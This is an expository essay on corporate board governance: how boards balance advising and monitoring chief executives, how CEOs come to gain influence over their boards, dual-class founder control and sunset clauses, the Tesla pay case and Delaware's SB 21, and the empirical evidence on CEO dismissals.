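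Dent objected that managers on a board present a united front, which would make their seats nearly useless to the outside directors. Faleye's results suggest that those seats have some value. But they support the case for informed directors much better than the case for friendly ones, because a finance director on the board is a source of information that the chief executive does not fully control. Faleye also cites a study of 250 of the largest American companies by Joseph and colleagues, which found that powerful chief executives were more likely to end up as the only insider on the board. A chief executive who wanted a trusting and well-informed board would be unlikely to arrange that.

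### If disclosure is compulsory

Adams and Ferreira's argument depends on the chief executive being able to withhold information, but many boards can get information that the chief executive would rather not share. German managers, for example, must report regularly to their supervisory boards. In the United States, the audit committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditors and maintains procedures for whistle-blowers. The *Audit Committee Guide 2023* (2023) tells committee members to ask tough questions of both management and the internal auditors, who are usually company employees. Contributors to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) argue that boards increasingly direct their companies' internal communications themselves.

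Reports and auditors that inform the board independently make silence less useful to a chief executive. The strict board in the earlier example overrules her with probability 0.8 once it is informed. If reports and auditors already tell it enough to overrule her with probability 0.3, talking adds only 0.5 to that probability. Her expected loss from talking is then $0.5 \times 15 = 7.5$, which is less than the 10 she gains from advice, so she talks. Compulsory reporting can thus encourage voluntary disclosure, and shareholders can have a stricter board without silencing her.

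But a rule can only require answers to questions that somebody has thought of. Adams and Ferreira considered letting the board punish a chief executive for withholding information, but rejected the idea partly because part-time directors may not know what information they need. An auditor can check last year's sales, but is much less likely to discover that the chief executive privately doubts next year's forecast or has dropped a promising alternative without mentioning it. Inviting other managers to occasional meetings helps somewhat, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review, it probably can't replace the continuing exchange that comes with a board seat.

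Compulsory disclosure may also leave the chief executive with less to disclose. Adams and Ferreira assume that the chief executive learns about projects without effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, learning takes effort, and a reporting rule that makes it easier for the board to intervene would weaken the chief executive's incentive to make that effort, even if everyone obeyed the rule.

Friendliness also has a limit, which matters more for dismissal. A chief executive who loses an argument over a new product suffers a setback, but one who reveals a serious failure may lose her job. Suppose she counts losing her job as a loss of 100, compared with 15 for the setback, and still values the board's advice at 10. She will then hide the failure from any board with more than a one in ten chance of dismissing her over it, and hardly any good board would have a lower chance than that. A trusted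 board may therefore hear a lot about strategy but little about the failures that would justify removing her. To learn about those, it needs information that reaches it without her permission, from auditors, staff or, for a safety board, test results.

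## The case that chief executives come to control their boards

Adams and Ferreira assume that shareholders choose how friendly a board will be. In practice, shareholders mostly elect the candidates the company chooses, and a chief executive who stays for years can influence that choice. A board may therefore start out independent and slowly become deferential, even though nobody breaks a rule and every director still passes the stock exchange's independence test.

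Myles Mace, whose field research Dent drew on, described deferential boards in *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971). Adams and colleagues summarise him as concluding that directors gave advice, provided some discipline and acted in a crisis. The advice mostly consisted of letting the chief executive try out ideas on them. The discipline came largely from managers knowing they would occasionally have to appear before a group of their peers. Boards did dismiss failing chief executives, but often reluctantly. Lorsch and MacIver (1989) thought boards too passive to provide much discipline. Others believe boards have since become less passive, and dismissals did become more common from the 1970s onwards.

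Passive directors may just be busy, rather than under anyone's control. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried made a stronger claim in *Pay without Performance* (2004). In *CEO-Board Dynamics*, Graham, Kim and Leary (2019) summarise their view as being that a chief executive with too much power over the choice of directors can make the board weaker than is good for the company. Hermalin also credits Bebchuk and Fried with the claim that weak boards tend to overpay.

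### How independence wears away

A chief executive can change a board most directly by changing its members. Committees of independent directors now handle nominations at most listed American companies, but the chief executive normally still approves the list, and shareholders nearly always elect everyone on it. Graham and colleagues found that the average board had about ten members, roughly six of them independent, and that about 0.75 independent directors left in an ordinary year. At that rate, if all independent directors are equally likely to leave, half of them will have joined under the current chief executive about five years into the job. Because this can happen without changing the board's share of independent directors, some researchers separately count the directors who joined under the current chief executive, calling them "co-opted".

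A chief executive can also influence what the board discusses. Whoever chairs the board usually sets its agenda. At the peak in the mid-1980s, the chief executive was also the chair at 73 per cent of the companies Graham and colleagues studied. They found that each extra year in office raised the probability of holding both posts by 2.2 percentage points. A chair who does not want to discuss succession can keep deferring the topic. The chief executive's staff also write most of the board's papers, and can mention a failing project only in an appendix.

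Directors have their own reasons to go along with this. A board seat brings a fee, useful contacts and some standing. The exchange's limit on payments to independent directors does not count the fee, so a retired director who lives mostly on board fees can still qualify as independent. Adams and colleagues describe a model by Warther (1998) in which each director has a private impression of the chief executive, and a director who reveals a bad impression and turns out to be in the minority risks losing the seat. Most of the board may then have doubts while each member waits for someone else to speak first.

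Directors can also defer to a chief executive out of gratitude rather than calculation. Voting against the person who invited them onto the board feels disloyal, and it gets harder after years of working together. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, considers a director's independence potentially compromised after nine years on the same board. *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value* (Celentano, 2020) counts such directors as dependent.

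All of this could protect a bad chief executive as easily as a good one. A record of success is different because it gives even a conscientious director a reason to defer.

### A bargain over pay and seats

Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998) models this last mechanism. In the model, the board negotiates away its independence without the chief executive deceiving or intimidating anybody.

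In the model, the directors first see a period of results and revise their estimate of the chief executive's ability. They can then dismiss her and hire a replacement, or keep her and negotiate over her pay and who will join the board. The new board decides whether to make the effort to collect more information about her. If it does, it can still dismiss her based on what it learns. The company then earns its final profits, which depend on the ability of whoever is in charge.

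A chief executive who has done badly has no bargaining power, because the board can replace her with someone who looks better. One who has done well is hard to replace, so she can ask for higher pay and for directors who will monitor her less. She wants less monitoring because she values the job beyond what it pays, and more information about her can only put that job at risk.

The directors in the model give the chief executive some extra pay, but they give up independence more readily. Adams and colleagues explain that the directors begin with the degree of independence they like best, so a small move away from it hurts them very little, just as a small step from a hilltop loses hardly any height. As an illustration that does not come from the model, suppose a move of size $x$ makes the directors worse off by $x^2$, while a pay rise of size $x$ makes them worse off by $x$. Their loss from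 a move of 0.1 in independence is then 0.01, and their loss from a pay rise of 0.1 is ten times as large.

The bargain also limits what a rule about board composition can achieve. If the law requires more independent directors but leaves the chief executive just as hard to replace, she can use her bargaining power to get something else. Celentano tried to measure that power by fitting an extended version of the model to data on American companies. This version includes the personal burden on directors of dismissing someone, which is greater for dependent directors. The estimates imply that chief executives capture most of the gains from the bargain. If boards and chief executives had equal bargaining power, boards would be 56 per cent more independent and would monitor three times as much. A legal minimum of independent directors would have only a modest effect. Nobody has observed boards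 with equal bargaining power, so these figures depend on the model being accurate.

### Why a proven chief executive gets less scrutiny

The earlier dismissal-rule example can show how little a board may seem to lose by making this bargain. The numbers are the same, except that dismissal now costs nothing, so the board dismisses any chief executive whose estimated ability falls below zero, the average for a replacement.

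Suppose that a chief executive's results average $+3$ over four years. The estimate of her ability rises to $+1.5$, and its variance falls to 0.5. After one more result $y$, the estimate will be

$$\hat\mu = \frac{2 \times 1.5 + 0.25\,y}{2.25},$$

which is below zero only if $y$ is below $-12$. On the board's own beliefs, the chance of a year that bad is about one in ten billion. A new chief executive falls below zero after any negative result, which happens half the time.

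Once a chief executive has proven herself, knowing her next result is therefore of practically no use to the board, and directors who find monitoring even slightly tiresome will stop. There is still a chance of about one in sixty that she is worse than an average replacement, but the board will not learn this from one more year's result.

A closer investigation would help only a little. Even with information eight times as precise as a year's results, the directors would dismiss the chief executive only if it came out below $-1.5$, which they would expect about once in 740 times. Directors who give up a strict nominating process to keep such a person may reasonably think they have made a good trade.

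### What nine decades of boards show

Hermalin and Weisbach (2003) concluded in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, from the research then available, that boards change with the chief executive's bargaining power. But most such research compared different companies at the same time. If companies with weak boards happen to keep their chief executives longer, that comparison will show that long-serving chief executives tend to have weak boards, even if no board ever changed.

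Graham and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same companies through several chief executives. They collected the names of officers and directors at companies on two American exchanges from 1918 to 2011, covering more than 87,000 company-years and 16,000 chief executives. They counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname.

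Board independence changes in the direction the bargaining model predicts. When an insider becomes chief executive, the independent share of the board rises by about 0.6 percentage points, then falls later in the chief executive's tenure. The fall occurs only among chief executives whose early results beat their industry's. Graham and colleagues also looked at 96 cases in which the previous chief executive had died or fallen seriously ill, so the board had not chosen when to make the change. Independence rose by 1.6 points in the year of the change, though the evidence for this smaller group is weaker. Part of the usual rise may occur because candidates for the top job sometimes join the board beforehand and leave when they lose, but that does not explain the later fall.

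But the changes are tiny. Over the whole period, each extra year in office reduced the independent share of the board by about 0.15 percentage points. At that rate, a chief executive would need roughly seventy years to turn one seat in ten from independent to dependent. Companies with unusually independent boards still tended to have them thirty years later. The timing also does not quite fit the model. A board should learn most about a new chief executive in the first few years, yet on average independence hardly changed in the first eight. When an outsider took over, independence fell by 2.8 percentage points at once and then recovered, which fits the case for informed directors better, since a newcomer needs colleagues who know the company.

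Boards may lose independence in ways that the study's small numbers do not capture. The records did not identify which directors were the company's lawyers or bankers, and the measure treats a director recruited by the current chief executive the same as one who arrived earlier. The study would therefore not detect a loss of independence that happened mostly through replacing one formally independent director with another who was friendlier to the chief executive.

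Graham and colleagues found that the link between a chief executive's long service and a less independent board disappeared after American rules in 2002 and 2003 required a majority of independent directors. The link between long service and chairing the board became stronger. We would expect this if chief executives who could no longer get a friendlier board asked to chair it instead, although the timing alone cannot prove that they did. These results come from a 2019 draft, and the article that followed, Graham, Kim and Leary (2020), reports the same overall pattern.

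### Earned trust or capture

The bargaining model and Bebchuk and Fried's argument both predict that successful chief executives will face weaker boards, but they differ on whether this is bad for shareholders. In the bargaining model, a board that stops watching a proven chief executive saves effort and keeps someone valuable. Under some theories of contracts, a chief executive who has done well also has more to lose from misbehaving, and so needs less watching. In Bebchuk and Fried's argument, the chief executive has used her position to escape supervision that the company still needs.

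High pay under a weak board does not prove that the chief executive controls the board. Hermalin offers two other explanations. A board that monitors little has more to gain from hiring a star chief executive, who will be expensive. Alternatively, the best chief executives may win both higher pay and less scrutiny.

Industry booms offer a better test, because they make chief executives look successful without showing any special ability. Directors who are judging ability should discount this success, while a chief executive who is capturing the board could use it to fill the board with friends. Graham and colleagues found no significant fall in board independence after strong years for the industry, but did find one after a company outperformed its industry. This favours the view that chief executives earn their boards' trust over the view that they capture their boards. The evidence is not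 strong, because even the effect of a company's own results is so small that a similar effect of luck would be easy to miss.

Graham and colleagues studied 336 departures of chief executives caused by death or ill health between 1950 and 2011. Around the announcement, the company's shares did about 3 percentage points better if the departing chief executive had served a long time, chaired the board or founded the company than if he or she had not. Investors apparently thought many companies with powerful chief executives would be better off under someone else, which is evidence against the view that these chief executives owe their power to rare ability.

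Another possible explanation for the reaction is that the company no longer has to provide the future rewards it had promised. These may have included a secure job, offered in advance to encourage good work. The evidence on founders is also mixed. Graham and colleagues cite a study by Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, which found that share prices fell on average when founders died suddenly. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the bargaining model, in which the board keeps a powerful chief executive because nobody better is available.

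The two readings can also both be right at different times. Hermalin assumes that a chief executive's ability is fixed, so old results remain as informative as new ones. In the example, results would have to average $-3$ for four years to bring the estimate back to zero. But someone who was excellent at expanding a company may be poor at shrinking it. Suppose a change in the market makes the old record much less reliable, and the variance of the board's estimate rises from 0.5 to 2. The board should then dismiss her after a result below $-3$, not $-12$, and monitoring is worth some effort again. But by then she may have recruited, in the good years, the directors who would have to notice the change. Salas (2010), cited by Graham and colleagues, fits this account, finding that share prices rose on the deaths of older, long-serving and founding chief executives only where the company had been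 doing badly in the years before.

The most informative cases are successful chief executives whose results turn bad. Graham and colleagues found that the share price had little more than half as much influence on whether long-serving chief executives left as on whether others did. This could be because a good record had earned them the board's patience, or because they had gained control of the board. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to compare chief executives with the same record and the same recent decline, some facing directors they had helped to choose and others facing directors who were there before them. The two groups should lose their jobs at about the same rate if the patience is earned, but those who helped to choose their directors should last longer if it comes from control.

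## The case for founders whom no board can remove

When some founders first sell shares to the public, they keep a special class of shares with extra votes. If these give them a majority of the votes, they can replace any director who opposes them. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) report in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* that over 40 per cent of initial public offerings in the United States in 2025 had such "dual-class" shares. Companies with them, including Alphabet, made up over 9 per cent of the US stock market's value between 2013 and 2022, compared with just over 2 per cent in the early 1980s. Many investors keep buying these companies' shares even though they know about the extra votes, which suggests that a chief executive nobody can remove may be less bad for shareholders than the case for monitoring boards implies.

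### Why a founder might need protection from investors

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, the legal scholars Goshen and Hamdani (2016) describe a founder who honestly wants to make money for all the shareholders. She believes her plan will earn more than the market return, partly for reasons outsiders cannot check, such as her own experience or a secret that rivals could copy. Goshen and Hamdani call this belief her "idiosyncratic vision". When the product is late, investors cannot tell whether she is incompetent, lazy, unlucky or nearly finished. Closer monitoring does not solve this, because people with the same facts can still disagree about the future.

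Suppose a business will be worth 500 if its plan works and nothing if it fails, and closing it today would recover 60. Investors who see a 10 per cent chance of success expect 50 from carrying on, so they want to close it. The founder sees a 30 per cent chance, expects 150 and wants to continue. Both sides are acting in good faith, and whoever has control will decide.

Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first company wanted cars they could sell immediately, while he wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. After the same quarrel at his second company, the investors replaced him, renamed the company Cadillac, and successfully produced the car he had designed. Ford insisted on control of his third company, the Ford Motor Company. As Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge, the story explains why founders value control but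 does not prove that founders are right.

The argument's weak point is that sincerity is not evidence of good judgement, since an overconfident founder believes in the 30 per cent just as firmly as a perceptive one. Goshen and Hamdani reply that the law need not distinguish the founders who are right from those who are wrong, as long as some will be right. That may satisfy an investor with shares in hundreds of companies, because one success like Ford can make up for many failures. It is less reassuring to employees, who usually depend on one company.

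### Ten per cent of the shares and most of the votes

Dual-class shares typically have equal rights to dividends but unequal votes. If a founder owns a fraction $f$ of all the shares, and each of hers has $v$ votes while everyone else's has one, her share of the votes is

$$\frac{fv}{fv + (1-f)}.$$

Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder owns ten that carry ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. She has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 per cent, with 10 per cent of the equity. With nine votes a share, she would have exactly half the votes. With twenty, she could keep a majority with slightly less than 5 per cent of the equity.

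She can still lose her majority if the company raises money by selling more shares. Twelve new shares with one vote each would leave her with 100 votes out of 202. A company can avoid this by selling a class of shares with no votes. Google, which has three classes, chose not to dilute its founders' control when it issued more stock in 2012. The founders told shareholders that long projects needed this protection, and gave the example of Android, which took over three years to appear on its first phone and another three to reach critical mass.

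The other shareholders are at risk because the founder makes every decision but bears only a tenth of the losses. Suppose a project costs the company $100 million but is worth $20 million to her personally, perhaps because it buys from another firm she owns. Her shares lose $10 million, so she comes out $10 million ahead while everyone else loses $90 million. If she needed 51 per cent of the equity to control the company, her shares would lose $51 million, and she would drop the project.

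For this reason Goshen and Hamdani prefer a controlling shareholder whose shares have one vote each, so she keeps control only while she has a lot of her own money at risk. They think dual-class shares expose investors to a high risk of mismanagement and self-dealing. Investors might still accept dual-class shares if they have great faith in the founder, or if she cannot afford a majority stake and offers no other kind of shares.

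### What happens as the company ages

Kim and colleagues give another reason for protecting founders, which does not depend on anyone misjudging the plan. A founder puts a great deal of work into the company early on and cannot take it back. Once she has done it, shareholders who can dismiss her have an incentive to bring in a manager who will take less for himself. If she expects this, she will work less hard in the first place. Extra votes remove the threat, but they also let her take more for herself as she becomes entrenched. In the model, the fraction of the company's cash flow that she diverts after $t$ years is

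$$b_t = \varphi\,(1 - e^{-\tau t}),$$

where $\varphi$ is the most she can ever divert and $\tau$ is how quickly she gets there. If, for illustration, $\varphi = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, she diverts 2 per cent after one year, 13 per cent after ten and 17 per cent after twenty. Dual-class shares should therefore make a young company more valuable and an old one less so.

To test this, Kim and colleagues collected data on American companies from 1971 to 2022. About 230 had switched from ordinary to dual-class shares, and about 350 had switched back. In the year a company adopted dual-class shares, its valuation, measured by Tobin's q, rose by 0.21 compared with companies that kept ordinary shares. Most of the gain lasted about five years, and after ten years it had essentially disappeared. Patent output rose and stayed higher. The stock market's first reactions were also consistent with the idea.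 When companies no more than twelve years old announced a switch to dual-class shares, their share prices rose by an average of 2.9 per cent. The reaction for older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, which made it slightly negative.

These companies chose when to switch, which could distort the comparison, although their valuations and patents had been moving in parallel with other companies' beforehand. The finding on innovation is less secure than the one on value. An earlier version of the research, Kim and Michaely's *Sticking around Too Long* (2019), found that maturing dual-class companies became less innovative than companies with ordinary shares. Both versions found that the valuation advantage fades, but Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, consider the wider evidence on value inconclusive.

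They also found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, reach much the same result once they exclude departures caused by the sale of the company. They also report that poor performance leads to departures about as often as earlier research found for chief executives generally. These findings count against the view that extra votes simply keep bad managers in place. But the chief executive of a dual-class company does not always hold the extra votes. A family that controls a company can dismiss a hired manager more easily than most boards can, and a founder may choose to step down when her own fortune is shrinking. We can learn little from an average across all these cases about a failing founder who has the votes and wants to stay.

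### Letting the extra votes expire

If the benefits fade while the risks grow, the obvious compromise is a time limit on the extra votes, which lawyers call a sunset. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) propose that the extra votes end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the controller vote to extend them. This gives the founder time to carry out her plan before she has to persuade other shareholders to let her keep the votes. Without a deadline, she has little reason to give them up, because they become more valuable to her over time.

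Kim and colleagues warn that a deadline on the founder's control could weaken the incentive to work hard at the start. When companies without a sunset gave up their dual-class shares, their valuations fell for a time, but companies with a sunset showed no discernible change. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that founders facing a sunset had invested less in the company, so less was lost when their control ended. Alternatively, investors may have known the date for years and already taken it into account.

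Bernard Sharfman objected to compulsory sunsets in a 2019 comment published by the CFA Institute, relying on research showing that a few stocks do far better than the rest. If one founder in a hundred produces most of the gains, a rule that removes her protection could lose shareholders more than it saves them on the other ninety-nine. But Bebchuk and Kastiel's version would let the other shareholders keep her protection in place. They have good reason to do so if they can recognise her, so the disagreement is again about whether outsiders can identify such founders.

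A sunset would come too late for many failures. Aran and colleagues found that most changes of chief executive at dual-class companies happened well before any sunset took effect.

### What directors can still do

Directors who dismiss a founder who holds most of the votes can expect her to replace them, so until those votes expire they mostly have to rely on persuasion. They may be well placed to persuade her because, unlike the chief executive in the friendly-board example, she can be frank without fearing that the board will overrule her. With the numbers from that example, the company would get the 20 from good advice but none of the 30 from an intervention. But a founder who does not want advice need not tell the board anything beyond what the law requires.

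Directors can also resign. If a director of an American listed company leaves over a disagreement with management, securities rules generally require the company to disclose it. The disclosure may alarm lenders, employees and possible investors, which will worry a founder who needs to raise money soon much more than one whose company is profitable. A director who resigns also loses their influence over the company, and the founder chooses the successor.

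WeWork, which rented out office space, is an example of what happens when such a founder needs money. In January 2019 the Japanese investor SoftBank invested at a valuation of $47 billion. That August, the prospectus for WeWork's share offering disclosed a 2018 loss of about $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion. It also disclosed that Adam Neumann, the co-founder and chief executive, had a majority of the votes through shares with twenty votes each, and that WeWork rented space in buildings he partly owned. Investors balked, even after the company halved his votes per share and considered a far lower valuation. The offering failed, which left WeWork short of cash.

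Under pressure from directors and investors, Neumann resigned as chief executive on 24 September 2019 and agreed to reduce his votes to three per share. He remained chairman and a very large shareholder. In October SoftBank offered a rescue that let him sell it up to about $970 million of shares and gave him a $185 million consulting fee and a loan of about $500 million to repay his bank. In return he left the board and gave up control of his votes. SoftBank later refused to complete the share purchase, but bought a smaller amount from him in 2021 after a lawsuit. WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

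Investors could therefore remove a founder who held a majority of the votes, but only once he needed their money, and they had to pay him to give up control. Goshen and Hamdani note that investors who provide money in stages have real control over whether a business continues. At a company that no longer needed outside money, the investors would have had much less to bargain with.

### Approving the founder's deals: Tesla

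Directors have a firmer role when the founder is on both sides of a transaction. If she wants the company to buy parts from another firm she owns, or to pay her more, somebody else should negotiate for the company. Shareholders who think the directors gave in can sue. Courts normally defer to directors' decisions under the business judgment rule. But when a controlling shareholder has a conflict of interest, they may apply the "entire fairness" standard, which usually requires the defendants to prove that both the price and the process were fair. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) criticizes Delaware courts for alternating between the two standards in cases about founders who run their companies.

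Elon Musk's pay at Tesla tested how far this protection reaches. Tesla had no shares with extra votes, and Musk held about 22 per cent of the stock in 2018. That year the board granted him options that could be worth about $56 billion if the company met a series of ambitious targets, and shareholders approved the plan. A man with nine shares sued, according to Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court’s Tesla decision* (2025). In January 2024, after a trial, the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the award. It held that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder and had not shown that the pay was entirely fair, according to O'Connell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package* (2025).

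In Tornetta v. Musk, the court sharply criticized the directors. The chair of the pay committee had known Musk for about fifteen years, and another member had invested with him and gone on holiday with his family. Tesla's general counsel, who did much of the work on the company's side, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. The court also found that Tesla had not properly informed shareholders when they approved the plan, partly because it had described key directors as independent.

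In 2024 Tesla's shareholders voted for the package again, but the Court of Chancery refused to change its decision. On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the award. It held that cancellation was the wrong remedy because nobody could restore the parties to their earlier positions. According to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*, the court reasoned that Musk would have gone unpaid for six years of work that he could not undo, and that shareholders could not return the benefits. The plaintiff received $1 in damages, and the court cut his lawyers' fee from $345 million to about $54.5 million.

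The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated Musk's pay without deciding whether it was fair or whether the second vote had ratified it, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025). Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* lists director independence and Musk's status as a controller among the other questions left open. The justices wrote that they had "varying views" on liability, Morris James (2026) reports, and the court neither endorsed nor rejected the criticism of the directors.

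Tesla's other shareholders had enough votes to replace the board, and the board could have dismissed Musk. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) describes this kind of power, arguing that some chief executives dominate their boards because people see them as uniquely valuable, not because they have formal influence over who becomes a director. A sunset on extra votes would not reduce such power.

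### What Delaware changed in 2025

Delaware's legislature made such lawsuits harder to win in March 2025, when it passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). The act followed decisions such as In re Match Group, which had extended entire fairness review to more transactions with controlling shareholders, according to Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). To avoid that review, a company had needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Now either is enough, except when the controller is taking the company private, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. If the company meets the conditions, its directors, officers and controller are protected from damages and from court orders undoing the deal, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds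 Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026).

A shareholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the act after the company made a $117 million purchase from its controlling shareholder. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act in Rutledge v. Clearway on 27 February 2026. The act also applies to transactions that predate it, but not to lawsuits completed or pending by 17 February 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *SB 21 Survives*.

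The act reduces the personal risk that directors of a controlled company take when they approve the founder's deals. It also makes their judgement matter more, because a committee of directors can now clear most of these deals without a vote of the other shareholders. The courts will usually presume that the committee's members are disinterested, even though the founder elected all of them. If the committee refuses, the founder can still seek the other shareholders' approval instead. Musk's 22 per cent of Tesla would be below the one-third threshold for a controller, though Tesla is now incorporated in Texas.

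Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Supreme Court Ruling Upholds Constitutionality of Increased Protections* concludes that SB 21 effectively undid protections for minority shareholders that courts had developed over many years. Goshen and Hamdani argued for tolerating some self-dealing because strict policing would also obstruct honest founders, but they wanted founders' freedom to depend on a large investment of their own. The act measures control by votes, so a founder with 10 per cent of the shares and 53 per cent of the votes can use the same protection as one who owns 53 per cent of the company.

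## Do independent boards dismiss failing chief executives?

Most listed American companies have no founder with a majority of the votes, so their directors can dismiss a chief executive without expecting to lose their own seats. It is hard to find out how often they do this, because companies do not have to say why a chief executive left.

### Counting dismissals

Boards force out 2 or 3 per cent of chief executives a year, by the usual counts. *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) puts the figure at 2.5 per cent for large and medium-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010. *Performance-induced CEO turnover* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2020) lists fourteen earlier studies, which class between 13 and 21 per cent of all departures as forced.

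These counts involve guesswork, because the board and the chief executive usually both want the departure to look voluntary. The most common method, which Robert Parrino devised in 1997, counts a departure as forced if the press reported that the board pushed the chief executive out. Without such reports, it counts anyone who left before the age of 60 as forced out unless the press reported death, ill health or another job. It also treats a retirement with less than six months' notice as suspicious. Some researchers, including Coles and colleagues, count every departure before the age of 60 as forced.

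Such rules miss some dismissals. If a board quietly tells a 63-year-old to go, the departure normally counts as a retirement. Jenter and Lewellen cite Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), who used private minutes of board meetings to find dismissals that nobody could have identified from public information. The rules also count some forced departures that have nothing to do with poor results. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, lost his job in August 2010 for violating the company's standards of conduct, after five years in which its shares had beaten the market by 101 per cent.

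### Departures caused by poor results

Jenter and Lewellen avoid the guesswork by not asking who made the decision. They ask how many chief executives would have stayed if results had been good. Write $P(x)$ for the yearly chance that a chief executive with results $x$ leaves, and $P_0$ for the same chance among the best performers, whose departures presumably have other causes. The chance that poor results cause a departure is then

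$$\frac{P(x)-P_0}{1-P_0}.$$

The denominator allows for people who would have left that year anyway.

Their sample covers 2,977 American companies and 2,727 chief executive departures from 1993 to 2011. They ranked companies by share performance relative to their industry over about three years. In the best tenth, 7.7 per cent of chief executives left each year, compared with 18.7 per cent in the worst tenth. The formula therefore gives a chief executive in the worst tenth a 12 per cent chance each year of losing the job because of poor results. The average across all companies is 4.4 per cent, which accounts for 38 per cent of all departures. A second method, which allows for a few such departures even among the best performers, raises that share to 55 per cent.

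Poor results thus end far more chief executives' tenures than the counts of forced departures suggest. Jenter and Lewellen think even their figures may be too low, partly because directors know things about performance that researchers cannot see. But the figures are a better measure of whether failing chief executives leave than of whether boards force them out, because they include people who quit before anyone asked them to.

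The new measure also weakens one argument that long-serving chief executives become safe from dismissal. Under Parrino's method, the rate of forced departures falls from 4.6 per cent in a chief executive's second year to 1.0 per cent after the sixteenth. The new measure's rate of departures caused by poor results falls only from 7.0 to 5.3 per cent over the same period. Long-serving chief executives tend to be older, so researchers have been counting many of their dismissals as retirements.

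### What boards react to

Jenter and Lewellen found that only the most recent three or four years of results affect departures, and that a bad year matters about as much in a chief executive's tenth year as in the early ones. In the earlier example, where the board learned about a chief executive's fixed ability, four good years protected her from dismissal after almost any fifth-year result. Boards' focus on recent results is reasonable if ability can change, which the example assumed it could not.

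Boards also seem to dismiss chief executives for bad luck. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, studied 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures at 3,042 companies from 1993 to 2009. They found that boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the whole industry had done badly, which is rarely one person's fault. An earlier version of the research, with data up to 2001, found that the probability of a forced departure rose by about half when the part of a company's performance that it shared with its industry fell from the 75th to the 25th percentile. A downturn might also reveal weaknesses that a boom had hidden, in which case some of these dismissals were justified. Still, a board that dismisses more chief executives after bad results is not necessarily better at identifying bad ones.

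Outside pressure also affects whether boards dismiss chief executives. Jenter and Lewellen looked at companies where misconduct had come to light, activist investors had started a campaign, or large institutions had sold their shares. Departures caused by poor results rose sharply around all three kinds of event, and a smaller fall in performance was enough to lead to one. It is hard to tell whether the directors had learned something new about the chief executive or had become more afraid of doing nothing.

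### The trouble with comparing boards

The classic evidence that independence matters is Michael Weisbach's 1988 comparison of American companies. According to *Board Structure and Monitoring* (Guo and Masulis, 2019), he found that chief executives' departures depended more on performance where outsiders held over 60 per cent of board seats than where they held under 40 per cent. Weisbach counted people as outsiders only if they neither worked for the company nor had extensive dealings with it or its senior managers.

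The case for monitoring boards predicts this result, but companies do not get their boards at random, so independence may not be the cause. Suppose two chief executives have equally bad years. One has ten good years behind her and has used her standing to bring friendly directors onto the board. The other is new and faces a board full of outsiders. If he is dismissed and she is not, independence will appear to be the reason, although any sensible board might have kept her and dismissed him because of their records. Guo and Masulis also point out that directors who care about their reputations may prefer to join boards that already watch management closely. Strict monitoring would then attract independent directors rather than result from their presence.

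After 1992, some British companies adopted the Cadbury committee's recommendations and others did not. Dahya and colleagues (2002) found that chief executives' departures became more sensitive to company performance at the companies that adopted the recommendations. But companies could refuse if they explained why, so boards that had already decided to be tougher may well have been more willing to comply.

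### When the rules forced companies to change

The American stock exchange rules of 2002 and 2003 left companies much less choice about how independent their boards were. Guo and Masulis followed 1,231 listed companies from 1996 to 2009. In 2001, a quarter of them lacked a majority of independent directors, and 69 per cent lacked a fully independent nominating committee. Guo and Masulis matched the companies that did not yet comply with companies in the same industry that did, but that had seemed about as likely not to comply, given their other characteristics. They then compared how the link between results and forced departures changed in the two groups once the rules applied. Any change that affected all boards after the Enron and WorldCom scandals should appear in both groups and cancel out.

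Before the rules, when a company's shares went from beating the market by 23 per cent to trailing it by 20 per cent, the chance of a dismissal rose by 1.5 percentage points at companies without an independent majority on the board. After the rules, the same drop raised the chance by a further 2.4 points at these companies, beyond any change at companies that had complied all along. At companies that had lacked an independent nominating committee, the effect was 1.7 points before the rules and grew by 2 points after them. These numbers are small because dismissals are rare, but the link between results and dismissal more than doubled.

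The rules also required independent audit and pay committees, but Guo and Masulis detected no effect from those requirements. This makes it less likely that the main results come from a general change at companies with old-fashioned boards. The main effect was larger where the board had been further from an independent majority, and where the chief executive had sat on the nominating committee.

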